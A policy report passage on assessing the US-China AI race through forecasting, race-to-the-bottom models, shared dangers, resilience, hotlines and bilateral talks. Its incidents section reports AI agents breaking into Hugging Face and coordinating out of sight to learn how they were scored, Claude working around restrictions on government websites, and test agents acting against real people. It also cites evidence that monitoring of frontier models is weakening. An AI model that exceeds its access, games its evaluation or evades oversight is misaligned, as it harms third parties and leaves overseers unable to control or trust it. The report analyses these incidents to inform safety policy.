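Suppose a forecaster expected American developers to reach some level of AI in December 2028 and Chinese developers to reach it seven months later. If the Americans get there in December 2026 and the Chinese in July 2027, the forecaster predicted the lag correctly even though both dates were two years too late. Similarly, someone in the 1950s could have expected long-range missiles to work later than they did and still have overestimated how many the Soviet Union had.

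The two errors also call for different responses. A government that has underrated AI needs to prepare sooner for what AI can do, whoever builds it. One that has overrated China may spend money on the wrong things or start an avoidable race. Fast progress makes mistakes about China more serious, since each month of lag matters more. But someone who forecasts the technology well may still know little about Beijing's plans.

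### Turning a vague claim into a testable one

"China is racing to AGI" could mean that a few Chinese companies want AGI, that the government funds research on it, or that Beijing has made it a national priority. The first two are already true, so someone defending the claim can always retreat to them. A testable version might read:

*By 31 December 2028, the Chinese government will have given one or two laboratories more than half of the country's advanced AI computing power for a project meant to build AGI. Probability: 16 per cent.*

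The assessor should also say who will judge the result and what happens if the evidence is unclear. The judgment could be based partly on Epoch AI's estimates of computing power. A project might remain secret for a while, so the judge could give a first verdict in early 2029 and a final one two years later.

The figure of 16 per cent comes from comparing the claim with a *rival hypothesis*, which the assessor writes down with equal care. Here it could be that Beijing mainly wants AI throughout the economy and treats AGI research as one bet among many. Suppose the assessor starts with a 20 per cent belief in a government race. If there is a race, such a project has a 60 per cent chance of appearing by the deadline. If there isn't, the chance is 5 per cent. The overall probability is:

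(0.2 × 0.6) + (0.8 × 0.05) = 0.16

These numbers also commit the assessor to changing their mind. If the project appears, belief in a race should rise to 0.12 / 0.16 = 75 per cent. If it does not, belief should fall to:

(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 10 per cent

If Beijing could hide such a project completely, finding no evidence of it would leave the estimate at about 20 per cent, whereas Team B's reasoning about submarines would have raised the estimate.

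The assessor should list other signs that would lower the estimate, such as Beijing continuing to limit imports of Nvidia's chips during a severe shortage, or spreading its own chips among many companies and provinces. People who doubt that there is a race should likewise list the signs that would change their minds. If they would interpret any Chinese AGI project as ordinary industrial policy, their view is untestable too.

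Once the outcome is known, someone has to score the forecast. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the result, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25.

| Forecast | Score if the project appears | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.71 | 0.03 |
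| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |

A single score proves little, because events with a 16 per cent chance do happen. An office would need dozens of forecasts before anyone could tell whether it usually exaggerates. It could score secret forecasts too, by sealing them and later publishing only the scores.

In 1978 the Senate committee asked for much of this. It wanted intelligence estimates to include their assumptions, any changes in probabilities, and any finding that showed a past estimate to be false. Reporting such findings would be especially useful for AI, where officials may still be relying on an assessment several months after a new model has made it outdated.

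Forecasters are harder to hold accountable for claims about 2045, because they will have moved on before anyone can check the results. An assessor can break a long-range claim into steps that can be checked sooner. Someone who expects China to gain more from AI by 2045 should be able to say what that implies for Chinese factory productivity in 2028, and should lower the probability they give the larger claim if that prediction fails.

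## When the main danger is not the rival

An assessor could forecast everything about China correctly and still miss the most important event. That event might come from a *shared danger*, a harm that can fall on all competitors whichever of them is ahead. For example, an AI system might cause a catastrophe by mistake or while pursuing aims its developers never intended. A small group might use AI to attack a power grid or make a biological weapon. The race could also do harm by giving developers a reason to skip tests they would otherwise have run.

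Net assessment takes its name from subtracting one rival's strength from the other's, and that subtraction tends to hide dangers they share. Suppose boats from Aldmark and Brenne are taking more fish from the strait than the stock can bear. An assessor scores Aldmark's overall position at 10 and Brenne's at 7, a lead of 3. If the fish disappear and each country loses 5, the scores fall to 5 and 2, and Aldmark still leads by 3. The rivalry may even have caused the loss, if each government let its boats take more because it feared the other's would.

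An assessor who watches only the capability lag can make the same mistake. If American and Chinese models both became twice as good at finding software flaws, the lag could stay at seven months while criminals gained a much better tool. *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary by the trade body techUK, lists lower barriers for malicious actors among the risks of more capable systems.

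The chance of disaster also depends on how many developers there are and how careful each one is. Suppose eight developers each run an independent 3 per cent risk of causing a disaster this year. The chance of at least one disaster is:

1 − 0.97⁸ ≈ 22 per cent

The total risk would fall from 22 per cent to about 11 per cent if every developer halved its own risk, but it would not change if the only difference were that the leader and the runner-up swapped places.

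### Warnings from inside the defence world

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, applied similar reasoning to the armed forces in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018). He accepted the reasons for seeking military superiority but denied that it amounts to security. Superiority helps to deter attacks but does not prevent accidents. Seeking it may make accidents more likely, because rivals soon acquire what the leader invents and some of them will spend less on safety. A computer virus or an AI system that escaped from a rival's control could then harm the United States too.

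Danzig also expected little from human supervision. In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), he said that "error is as important as malevolence", because the technologies are so complex and opaque that even clever people misjudge them. He warned that by the time a decision reaches the human operator, it is probably too late.

He predicted that the American national security establishment would lose control of its own creations several times. The prediction is hard to test, especially because he thought nobody could reliably estimate the risks. But it has precedents, since nuclear weapons, aviation and computer networks have all had serious accidents in the country that led their development.

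Fifteen years earlier, Marshall's Office had commissioned a study of a danger that did not come from an enemy. Schwartz and Randall (2003), in *An Abrupt Climate Change Scenario*, imagined that melting ice and heavier rain shut down the ocean circulation that warms northern Europe. In their scenario, the circulation collapses in 2010, and within ten years northern Europe is up to 6 degrees Fahrenheit colder. They modelled this on a real cooling about 8,200 years ago. The circulation did not collapse in 2010, but they had called the scenario plausible rather than likely, and had reported climate scientists' warning that it was extreme in both extent and size.

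So the Office could examine a shared danger, even though it seems to have neglected terrorism and the internet. But Schwartz and Randall gave much of their attention to which countries would fight each other. Their timeline has France and Germany skirmishing over the Rhine in 2022, and American and Chinese naval forces confronting each other in the Persian Gulf in 2025. They also judged that the United States would be well placed compared with other countries, even in a continuous state of emergency. An assessor who recorded only relative positions could therefore count a global catastrophe as an American gain.

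### Developers lose control of their agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside evaluator METR, the attack lasted several days and the agents coordinated it on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that there were roughly 700 agents and that OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. METR found that their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test. China was not involved, and a scorecard comparing the United States and China would list the same hacking ability as an American strength.

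Three months later, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had worked around restrictions and taken other unintended actions on outside websites, including some belonging to American federal, state and local agencies. The company judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in incidents it had reported that summer. The White House then directed AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

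The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, also had trouble. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents in one of AISI's hacking tests took sustained action against real people, beyond anything their task required. AISI paused its riskiest tests until it had tightened controls on internet access and could monitor tests as they ran.

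Monitoring is also getting harder. Developers commonly have one AI check what another does and how it reasons. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties of frontier models that let such checks work were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a model. A comparison of released models, like the one that produced the eight-month estimate for DeepSeek, would miss any harm that came before release.

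None of these incidents was a catastrophe, and nobody has shown that competition caused them. The public accounts come from American and British organisations, so we can't tell from them whether Chinese laboratories have fewer accidents or just report fewer. But the accounts do show that a frontier developer can lose control of hundreds of agents for days.

### A model of two careless teams

Competition could make such failures more likely if precautions take time. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, turned this idea into a small mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is:

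score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have full enmity (e = 1) and capability can be at most 2. The stronger team happens to have a capability of 1.5 and the weaker one 1.2, and how they act depends on what they know.

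If neither team knows even its own capability, both take complete precautions. Cutting safety by 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by half a percentage point, but it would also add one percentage point of disaster risk in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel, so the team has no reason to cut safety.

If each team knows only its own capability, each does best by setting its safety level at half its capability. The stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.75 and wins, with a 25 per cent chance of disaster.

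If both capabilities now become public, the weaker team can see that it would score 1.2 by dropping all its precautions, and with full enmity it has nothing to lose by trying. The stronger team therefore has to score at least 1.2, which limits its safety level to 0.3. The chance of disaster rises to 70 per cent, although neither team has become more capable or more hostile.

Openness helps when the gap is wide. If the weaker team's capability were 0.6, the stronger team could keep its safety at 0.9, and the risk would be 10 per cent instead of 25. In general, with public information:

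leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

The next table averages over every possible pair or group of teams, using the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
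| Five teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When µ is smaller, skill varies less between teams, so cutting corners has more effect on who wins, and the second row is therefore worse than the first. Halving the enmity, as in the third row, cuts the risk in every column and makes openness safer than private knowledge, because the trailing team now has something to lose from a disaster. With as many teams as in the last row, the danger is high whatever they know. That row may be the closest to AI, since several American companies are racing each other as well as China.

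Nobody can measure µ or e for real laboratories, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that every precaution slows development. Some precautions probably make up for the delay by attracting customers, who don't want an assistant that breaks into websites. The model is useful for showing the direction of the effects, but even that depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins.

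### When the better team can lose

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped that assumption. In their model two states race to build a dangerous military technology, and luck plays a part. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1's chance of winning is:

P = e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

In this formula e is the mathematical constant 2.718..., not enmity. The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. If state 1 leads by 0.2, it wins 55 per cent of the time at m = 1 and 88 per cent at m = 10.

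Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners gives a state a larger advantage. In a simulation with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge was riskier than private knowledge when m, the decisiveness of the race, was above about 6, and safer below that. A state that knows it is far behind can give up the race, whereas one that only suspects it is weak may gamble.

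In another version of the model, the loser's precautions matter too, because both states test or use the technology. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it spends less on safety. If the two states' precautions count equally, safety can fall by half. AI looks more like this version than the original, since China will run advanced systems even if the United States builds them first.

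The historical cases are suggestive at best. During the missile gap, the United States wrongly believed that it was behind, and by 1965 it had built over 1,000 intercontinental missiles. True information might have prevented much of that build-up. With Sputnik, true information had the opposite effect. Once everyone could see that the Soviet satellite was in orbit, Eisenhower hurried an American programme that he had previously given low priority. A launch failed in December 1957, and another succeeded the following month. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases cannot also test it. The missile build-up was also mostly a race for numbers, while the model concerns a race to build something new.

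*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even a large shared danger may not make rivals slow down. Suppose Red will deploy a risky system next month unless Blue deploys one first, and either system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a global disaster. Blue faces the same 10 per cent chance whether it goes first or waits, so its decision depends on the prize and not on the size of the disaster. This reasoning fails if Red would also wait. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could instead drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. Much depends on whether each government believes that the other would stop.

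### An accurate assessment can speed up a race

A published net assessment moves both sides towards the right-hand column of the table, where everyone knows everyone's position. CAISI's eight-month estimate, for example, gave Washington reason to think its lead was small and Beijing reason to think catching up was realistic. Openness does the most harm if both governments also believe that a small lead will settle everything, as the sprint account implies. If they share Ding's view that wide use matters more than invention, an eight-month gap should alarm them much less.

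How an assessor describes the contest may therefore affect the danger more than the estimate of the lag. Writing that the first country to reach AGI wins permanently makes officials see winning as more decisive, whether or not the claim is true. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly argue that hype can add risk if it leads governments to expect rapid and certain progress without good reason.

Secrecy only partly solves this problem. A secret finding that Red is close behind can still make Blue hurry, and Red may notice without knowing why. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that what one side regards as reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other. Neither model covers a race in which only one side knows both positions, so they can't show whether such a race would be safer.

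An assessor also cannot keep rivals ignorant of each other's capabilities by staying quiet. Developers publish their test scores, Epoch AI publishes estimates of their computing power, and politicians will cite the most alarming figure if nobody supplies a better one. In the missile gap, inflated estimates sped up the arms race, and accurate ones would have slowed it. The models give an assessor good reason to consider how each side will react to a finding before publishing it, but little reason to publish a false or vague one.

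### The case for staying ahead

Many people who worry about these dangers still want the United States to keep a long lead, and the first model partly supports this view. A leader that is far ahead can take precautions that a leader in a close race cannot. If American developers slowed down alone, a less careful developer might reach the same dangerous capability soon after, and the world would have gained little. A Chinese victory might also be the worse outcome, if it gave an authoritarian government lasting power over other countries. Anthropic and Bill Drexel have both argued for extending the American lead, and Drexel's evidence on censorship gives some reason to fear accidents in China more.

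In a model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a democracy racing an autocracy takes fewer precautions than it would against another democracy, because it expects the autocracy to cut corners.

A lead improves safety only if a laboratory uses the extra time for safety work. How much time it can use depends on its lead over the next team, which may be another American company. If a laboratory is eight months ahead of DeepSeek but three weeks ahead of a competitor in San Francisco, it can take about three weeks of extra precautions before it falls behind. A law that bound all American developers could let them use the rest of the eight months. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that supporters of racing have a reason to oppose such rules, because rules slow down their own side. If that opposition succeeded, laboratories could not use most of the time that racing was supposed to give them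 for safety.

The lead also has to be secure. A thief who copied a model's weights could erase the lead overnight, and even without theft, Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier.

A trailing rival also must not respond by gambling, which could include sabotaging the leader's data centres. *Safety Not Guaranteed* examines when a state uses a risky technology before learning to make it safe. A trailing state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, holds back until it has caught up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise related work by two of the same researchers, which found that a wider gap lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high. China is trailing but very capable, so a longer American lead might make things safer or more dangerous depending on how hostile the two governments become.

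Safety researchers also have to make good use of the time a lead provides. AISI's findings are discouraging because they suggest that newer models are harder to monitor. A year's lead is less useful if the leader uses it to build systems that it understands less well.

Finally, the harm racing prevents by making a rival's victory less likely has to outweigh the harm it risks. Suppose racing makes a Chinese victory 20 percentage points less likely and a shared disaster 5 points more likely. Racing is then worthwhile if a Chinese victory would be more than a quarter as bad as the disaster, which many reasonable people would accept. If racing instead adds 20 points of disaster risk, a Chinese victory would have to be worse than the disaster, which hardly anyone could accept if the disaster is human extinction.

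Nobody has good estimates of either number. The case for a lead is strongest when the leading country requires its developers to use part of that lead on safety, and it is a much weaker argument for going as fast as possible.

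## Adding shared dangers to the assessment

An assessor uses trends, doctrine, asymmetries and scenarios to compare Blue with Red, so a danger to both has no obvious place in the assessment. Jackson, of RAND, has argued in print for counting resilience, a country's ability to withstand AI accidents and recover from them, as a competitive strength. The assessor could instead keep a separate account of dangers common to both sides, or treat AI systems as a further actor with its own behaviour. These last two extensions of Marshall's method are this report's own suggestions, though both borrow from arms control and wargaming.

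### The AI pentathlon and normal accidents

Jackson starts from the five races that Kahl and Mitre identified, which he calls a pentathlon: developing AGI, using AI throughout the economy, applying it to military power, dominating the global AI market, and avoiding a race to the bottom on safety. He argues that resilience helps a country in all five.

He bases this on the theory of "normal accidents", in which the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some complicated systems are bound to have serious accidents. In these systems, faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, as when two failures start a fire and disable the fire alarm. The systems are also tightly coupled, so events follow each other too fast for operators to isolate the failed part. A university also has many unexpected interactions, but its failures rarely spread because it has spare time and other ways of getting things done.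 Companies are now putting AI agents, which act quickly and sometimes unpredictably, into systems that already worried Perrow. Jackson concludes that countries should expect regular AI accidents even if developers take precautions.

That conclusion is plausible but not certain. Air travel is also complex and tightly coupled, and decades of accident investigation have made it very safe. An assessor should therefore count AI accidents and near misses each year instead of assuming a rate.

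Jackson measures success by *net benefit*, which is what a country gains from AI minus its losses from accidents, misuse and disruption, added up over the years. He describes four futures. In the mildest, accidents are small and local, and in the worst, losses far exceed gains. He leaves out human extinction and universal abundance. In the two middle futures, where losses are slightly below or slightly above gains, a country that gets advanced AI second can still come out ahead if its losses from accidents are just 5 per cent smaller.

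He illustrates this with graphs that have no numbers on them. Suppose, as an invented example, that advanced AI brings each country 100 units a year and that the winner starts seven months before the runner-up. If the winner's accidents cost c units a year, the runner-up overtakes it after:

7 months × (100 − 0.95c) / 0.05c

| Winner's accident costs per year | Winner's net benefit per year | Runner-up's net benefit per year | When the runner-up overtakes |
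|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 81 | After 47 years |
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | After 12 years |
| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | After 23 months |
| 102 | −2 | 3.1 | Already ahead when it starts |

A slightly more resilient country therefore wins soon only if accidents use up nearly all the gains. A much more resilient one can win soon even when accidents use up far less. If accident losses were 50, a runner-up that halved its own would overtake the leader in 21 months.

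Accidents do not seem very costly yet. To show how one firm's error can spread, Jackson cites a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed Windows computers around the world in 2024. The crash had nothing to do with AI and cost about $13 billion, less than 3 per cent of what American firms spent on AI in 2025. Jackson accepts that AI accidents so far have been fairly cheap and have mostly hurt whoever caused them.

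Resilience is still worth adding to an assessment, because much of it can be measured. An assessor could find out how long a hospital can work without its AI, or whether a data centre can shut down one customer's misbehaving agent without cutting off everyone else. Most precautions of this kind work whether a failure was an accident or an attack, so a government can act before it knows which. They also don't require an agreement with the rival. Yet Jackson finds that neither the American AI plan of 2025 nor China's latest five-year plan treats managing AI risk as a source of national advantage.

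The main objection is that resilience does not help in a disaster from which nobody recovers. Leaders who think their country is resilient may also take bigger risks, or tolerate a global accident because the rival would suffer more. And a careful company may gain little if its suppliers are careless. Jackson recognises this last problem and suggests that businesses work together on it.

### Comparing speed and care

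A second invented example covers the disasters that Jackson leaves out. A government can choose a fast AI policy, worth 100 after ten years, or a careful one, worth 80. A disaster in any of those years reduces the total to zero, and care cuts the yearly risk of disaster to a quarter. If p is the yearly risk under the fast policy, the expected results are:

fast = 100 × (1 − p)¹⁰

careful = 80 × (1 − p/4)¹⁰

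| Yearly risk under the fast policy | Chance of disaster within ten years | Expected result, fast | Expected result, careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% if fast, 2% if careful | 90 | 78 |
| About 2.9% | 26% if fast, 7% if careful | 74 | 74 |
| 5% | 40% if fast, 12% if careful | 60 | 71 |

The careful policy is better once the fast policy's yearly risk exceeds about 2.9 per cent. If the careful policy were worth only 60, that threshold would rise to 6.5 per cent.

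Nobody can measure the yearly risk of an AI disaster well enough to say whether it is 1 or 5 per cent. But officials can use the calculation to ask whether the risk is below the threshold, which is more useful than asking whether they are for or against speed. Someone who prefers the fast policy should be willing to say that it is below the threshold and explain why.

### A separate account of common dangers

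The example so far has one country in it. Suppose Blue and Red both face this choice, each cares only about its own result, and a disaster in either country ruins both. If the fast policy has a yearly risk of 2 per cent, Blue can expect:

| | Red is fast | Red is careful |
|---|---|---|
| Blue is fast | 67 | 78 |
| Blue is careful | 62 | 72 |

Each country does better by being fast, whatever the other does, so both end up with 67 when both could have had 72. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and with these numbers it arises when the yearly risk is between about 1.5 and 2.9 per cent. Below that range, both countries are better off going fast. Above it, each does better by being careful even if the other is not, though it still gains a lot if the other is careful too. At 5 per cent, for example, a careful Blue's expected result rises from 42 to 62 if Red also becomes careful.

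Blue and Red are level in both cases, so the five points each lost would appear only in a separate account. For each danger, the assessor would write down who could cause it, who would notice it first, what each government is doing about it, and whether Blue can reduce it alone. The first entry for the strait would be the fish stock.

The assessor should not subtract anything in this account from the scores in the main comparison. The account is useful mainly because it separates dangers Blue should address immediately from those that require an agreement with Red. A government that confuses the two may wait for a treaty before fixing the software in its own hospitals.

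Officials could easily ignore such an account, especially if it were an appendix to a report about China. Few dangers are equally bad for both sides, and a government that expects to suffer less has less reason to cooperate. A detailed list of Blue's weak points would also help an attacker, so parts of it would have to stay secret. The account is still worth including, but these problems are reasons to put it at the front of the assessment and to publish only a shorter version.

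### AI systems as a further actor

METR's account of the agents that broke into Hugging Face describes their motives, coordination and methods, which an assessor would also want to know about a rival. The assessor could therefore describe the main AI systems as well as the countries: what each system can access, what it has done without permission, how long people took to notice, and whether it behaves differently when it seems to be being tested.

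In a wargame, a separate team could play the AI systems on both sides. Suppose Aldmark and Brenne both buy self-steering patrol boats. The team would know from trials that the boats sometimes cross the treaty line to save fuel, and it would have them cross when neither navy expected it. The Control team could introduce the same event, but people whose only job is to study the boats would probably find more ways for things to go wrong.

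This approach carries a risk similar to mirror-imaging. Players may treat the AI as having a single will and human ambitions, when there are many systems from many developers, each running as thousands of copies. Their behaviour can also change with every new version, while a navy's habits last for decades. And if players blame "the AI" for an accident, they may overlook the company that gave it too much access. The team should therefore rely only on behaviour observed in tests or in use, and label anything else as speculation.

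The separate account is the best of the three amendments to adopt first because it needs the fewest assumptions about AI. Resilience can easily be added to the asymmetries already in the main comparison. The further actor is more useful in games than in forecasts until there is better evidence on how AI systems behave.

### Hotlines and locks on warheads

The United States and the Soviet Union managed a common danger while continuing to compete. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between their leaders took hours to arrive. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the "hotline". In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why American aircraft were heading towards the area. Soviet commanders could otherwise have mistaken the flights for the start of an American intervention.

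Other measures needed no agreement. From the early 1960s the United States fitted many of its nuclear weapons with coded locks, called permissive action links, so that a rogue officer or a thief could not set them off. American officials described the idea in public, partly in the hope that the Soviets would copy it. Locks on Soviet warheads made Americans safer too, and describing the idea revealed nothing about how to win a war. In 1971 the two countries did reach an agreement, promising to maintain safeguards against accidental launches and to notify each other of any accident that might lead to a nuclear explosion.

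These measures had limits. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said the US Air Force had set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that the codes would not delay a launch. The Air Force denies this. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed that it was a false alarm, and the hotline played no part. An assessor should therefore check whether a safeguard exists and whether the people concerned use it.

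AI is harder to manage than nuclear weapons. Companies own most of the AI, while governments own all the warheads. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so releasing one is like giving away a warhead together with the means to unlock it. Sharing test methods may also help a rival build better models, whereas sharing the idea of a warhead lock did not help a rival build better warheads.

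It may also be unclear whether an accident has happened. ThePrint reports that OpenAI agents took over a German website in the spring of 2026 and used it as a bulletin board for other agents, and that the public learned of this only shortly before the September talks. A missile launch, by contrast, is visible within minutes, and it is usually clear who fired it. A scholar quoted in aisafetychina's *China US launch AI dialogue* warns that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. This risk makes an AI hotline more valuable, but a country can use it to warn another only after somebody has noticed the problem and decided to admit it.

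### What the US-China talks produced

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The two governments then held no official AI dialogue for more than two years. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) finds this gap remarkable given how fast AI was developing.

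The United States and China resumed talks on AI in September 2026 as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two countries agreed to hold a continuing dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with another round due in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

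*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But a week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

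Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they favoured "at least minimum guardrails", but told NBC that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). It is unclear whether the separate round planned for that month took place.

The most specific result is an agreement that a human must be involved before either country launches a major military operation. Bessent describes it in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement goes further than a 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it would be hard to verify, and an officer could count as "involved" by approving an AI's recommendation within seconds, without exercising much judgment.

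The United States and China have some room to cooperate, but not much. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), David Edelman says that an unofficial dialogue between them on AI rests on mutual interest rather than trust. Mutual interest is enough for an alert channel, joint exercises or agreed terms, because each side benefits from them even if it suspects the other. A shared limit on the pace of AI development would require far more trust or inspection, and neither government seems ready for that. The United States tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent still describes an American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

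In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) suggests a topic between those extremes: what developers must do before they release a system. Each country could set these duties in its own law and tell the other what they are. A good early test of the talks will be whether either government uses the channel by the end of 2027 to report an embarrassing accident of its own.

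### Can companies lawfully agree to slow down?

The table for Blue and Red could also describe two American laboratories. Each might prefer to be careful if the other were too, but an agreement between them could be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially strict about agreements to limit output. A promise by several companies to hold back better models for six months could look like such an agreement.

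The legality of such a promise is open to dispute. The companies could argue that they had paused for safety and had not raised prices or divided up customers. A critic could answer that customers would still have to wait for better products, and that the law exists to prevent this kind of harm.

Executives who merely call for a slowdown in public run less risk. Courts usually want evidence of an actual agreement, and similar public statements are weak evidence of one. Developing common safety tests also carries much less legal risk than agreeing on release dates. But good intentions are a poor defence for an agreement that restricts competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. It rejected the society's argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, and said such arguments should be made to Congress.

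Congress could exempt safety agreements between AI companies from antitrust law. Jackson quotes a list of options for protecting infrastructure after the attacks of September 2001, and the list included antitrust protection for companies that acted together. But leading companies could use a safety agreement to keep out smaller rivals or raise prices.

Developers could probably share test results and warnings if regulators published guidance on what the law allows. For a slowdown, a law that imposed the same precautions on every developer would be legally safer than a private agreement, because companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. The law would also bind developers that had refused to join an agreement, but not Chinese developers, so its value would depend partly on what Beijing required of them.

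## Who should do the work, and with what access

A net assessment depends on people who can find unflattering facts about their own side and report them to someone with the power to act. Marshall's Office, the longest-running attempt to organise such people, kept its design for half a century, until a defence secretary closed the Office with a memo.

### The design of the Office

The Office had about a dozen civilian and military staff and cost $10 million to $20 million a year, according to The New York Times (2025). That was at most one dollar in every 42,500 of the Pentagon's $850 billion budget. Such a small staff had no weapons programme to defend, but it also could not be expert in everything, so the director paid for outside studies by people the government would never have employed full-time.

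The director advised the secretary of defence and the deputy secretary directly. In 1974 Marshall told an admiral that the navy's measures for comparing the two fleets were crude. If his comments had gone through officials who also had to negotiate the navy's budget, those officials might have softened them.

Directors also stayed for a long time. *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026) dates Marshall's term from November 1973 to January 2015 and that of his successor, James Baker, from May 2015 to March 2025. Two permanent directors covered almost all of 51 years, long enough to follow a trend through many changes of president. Neither had to worry about offending the people who would choose his next posting.

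The Office's readership was sometimes as small as its staff. The New York Times quotes Eliot Cohen, who wrote that some studies "went to only one or two consumers". With so few readers, the Office could more safely be frank about American weaknesses.

### Complaints about the contracts

The same arrangements left few people able to check the Office's work. A director who stays for 41 years and hands out research money has a lot of influence over who becomes an expert in his field. The think tank CSBA, for instance, reportedly relied on the Office for a large share of its budget. Its analysts may have been sincere, but they had a reason not to tell Marshall he was asking the wrong questions.

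Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, pressed the Office about its contracts for years. One case involved Stefan Halper, an academic and FBI informant whom the Office had paid about $1 million for several studies. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the Office could not show that Halper had visited the places or met the people named in one of his contracts. A broader audit in 2022 also found poor oversight of the Office's contracts, including payments that officials had approved without properly checking the work.

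On 7 February 2025 Grassley wrote to the new defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, questioning whether the Office was still necessary. He accused it of "financial waste" and asked for information about the net assessments it had produced since 2007, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*.

The Office's defenders answer that it was cheap and did work nobody else would do. In his CNAS essay, Krepinevich calls its research money "budget dust" by Pentagon standards and says its analysis was often contrarian. The New York Times adds that the Office took on high-risk research, so some of its studies produced no immediate result. Yang (2025) argues in *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* that closing the Office would push the Pentagon towards short-term priorities and weaken American analysis of China.

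Those are good reasons to have such an office, but they don't answer Grassley's question about what this one had produced. The Office could have answered much of it by publishing the titles and dates of its assessments while keeping the contents secret. Bad paperwork doesn't show that the research was bad, though, and the Pentagon could have fixed the contract files without dispersing the Office's analysts.

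### Closure and a smaller return

On 13 March 2025, Hegseth ordered the Office's civilian staff reassigned, its officers returned to their services and its contracts cancelled. But Breaking Defense reports that he also gave the deputy secretary 30 days to plan a rebuilt office that fitted Hegseth's priorities.

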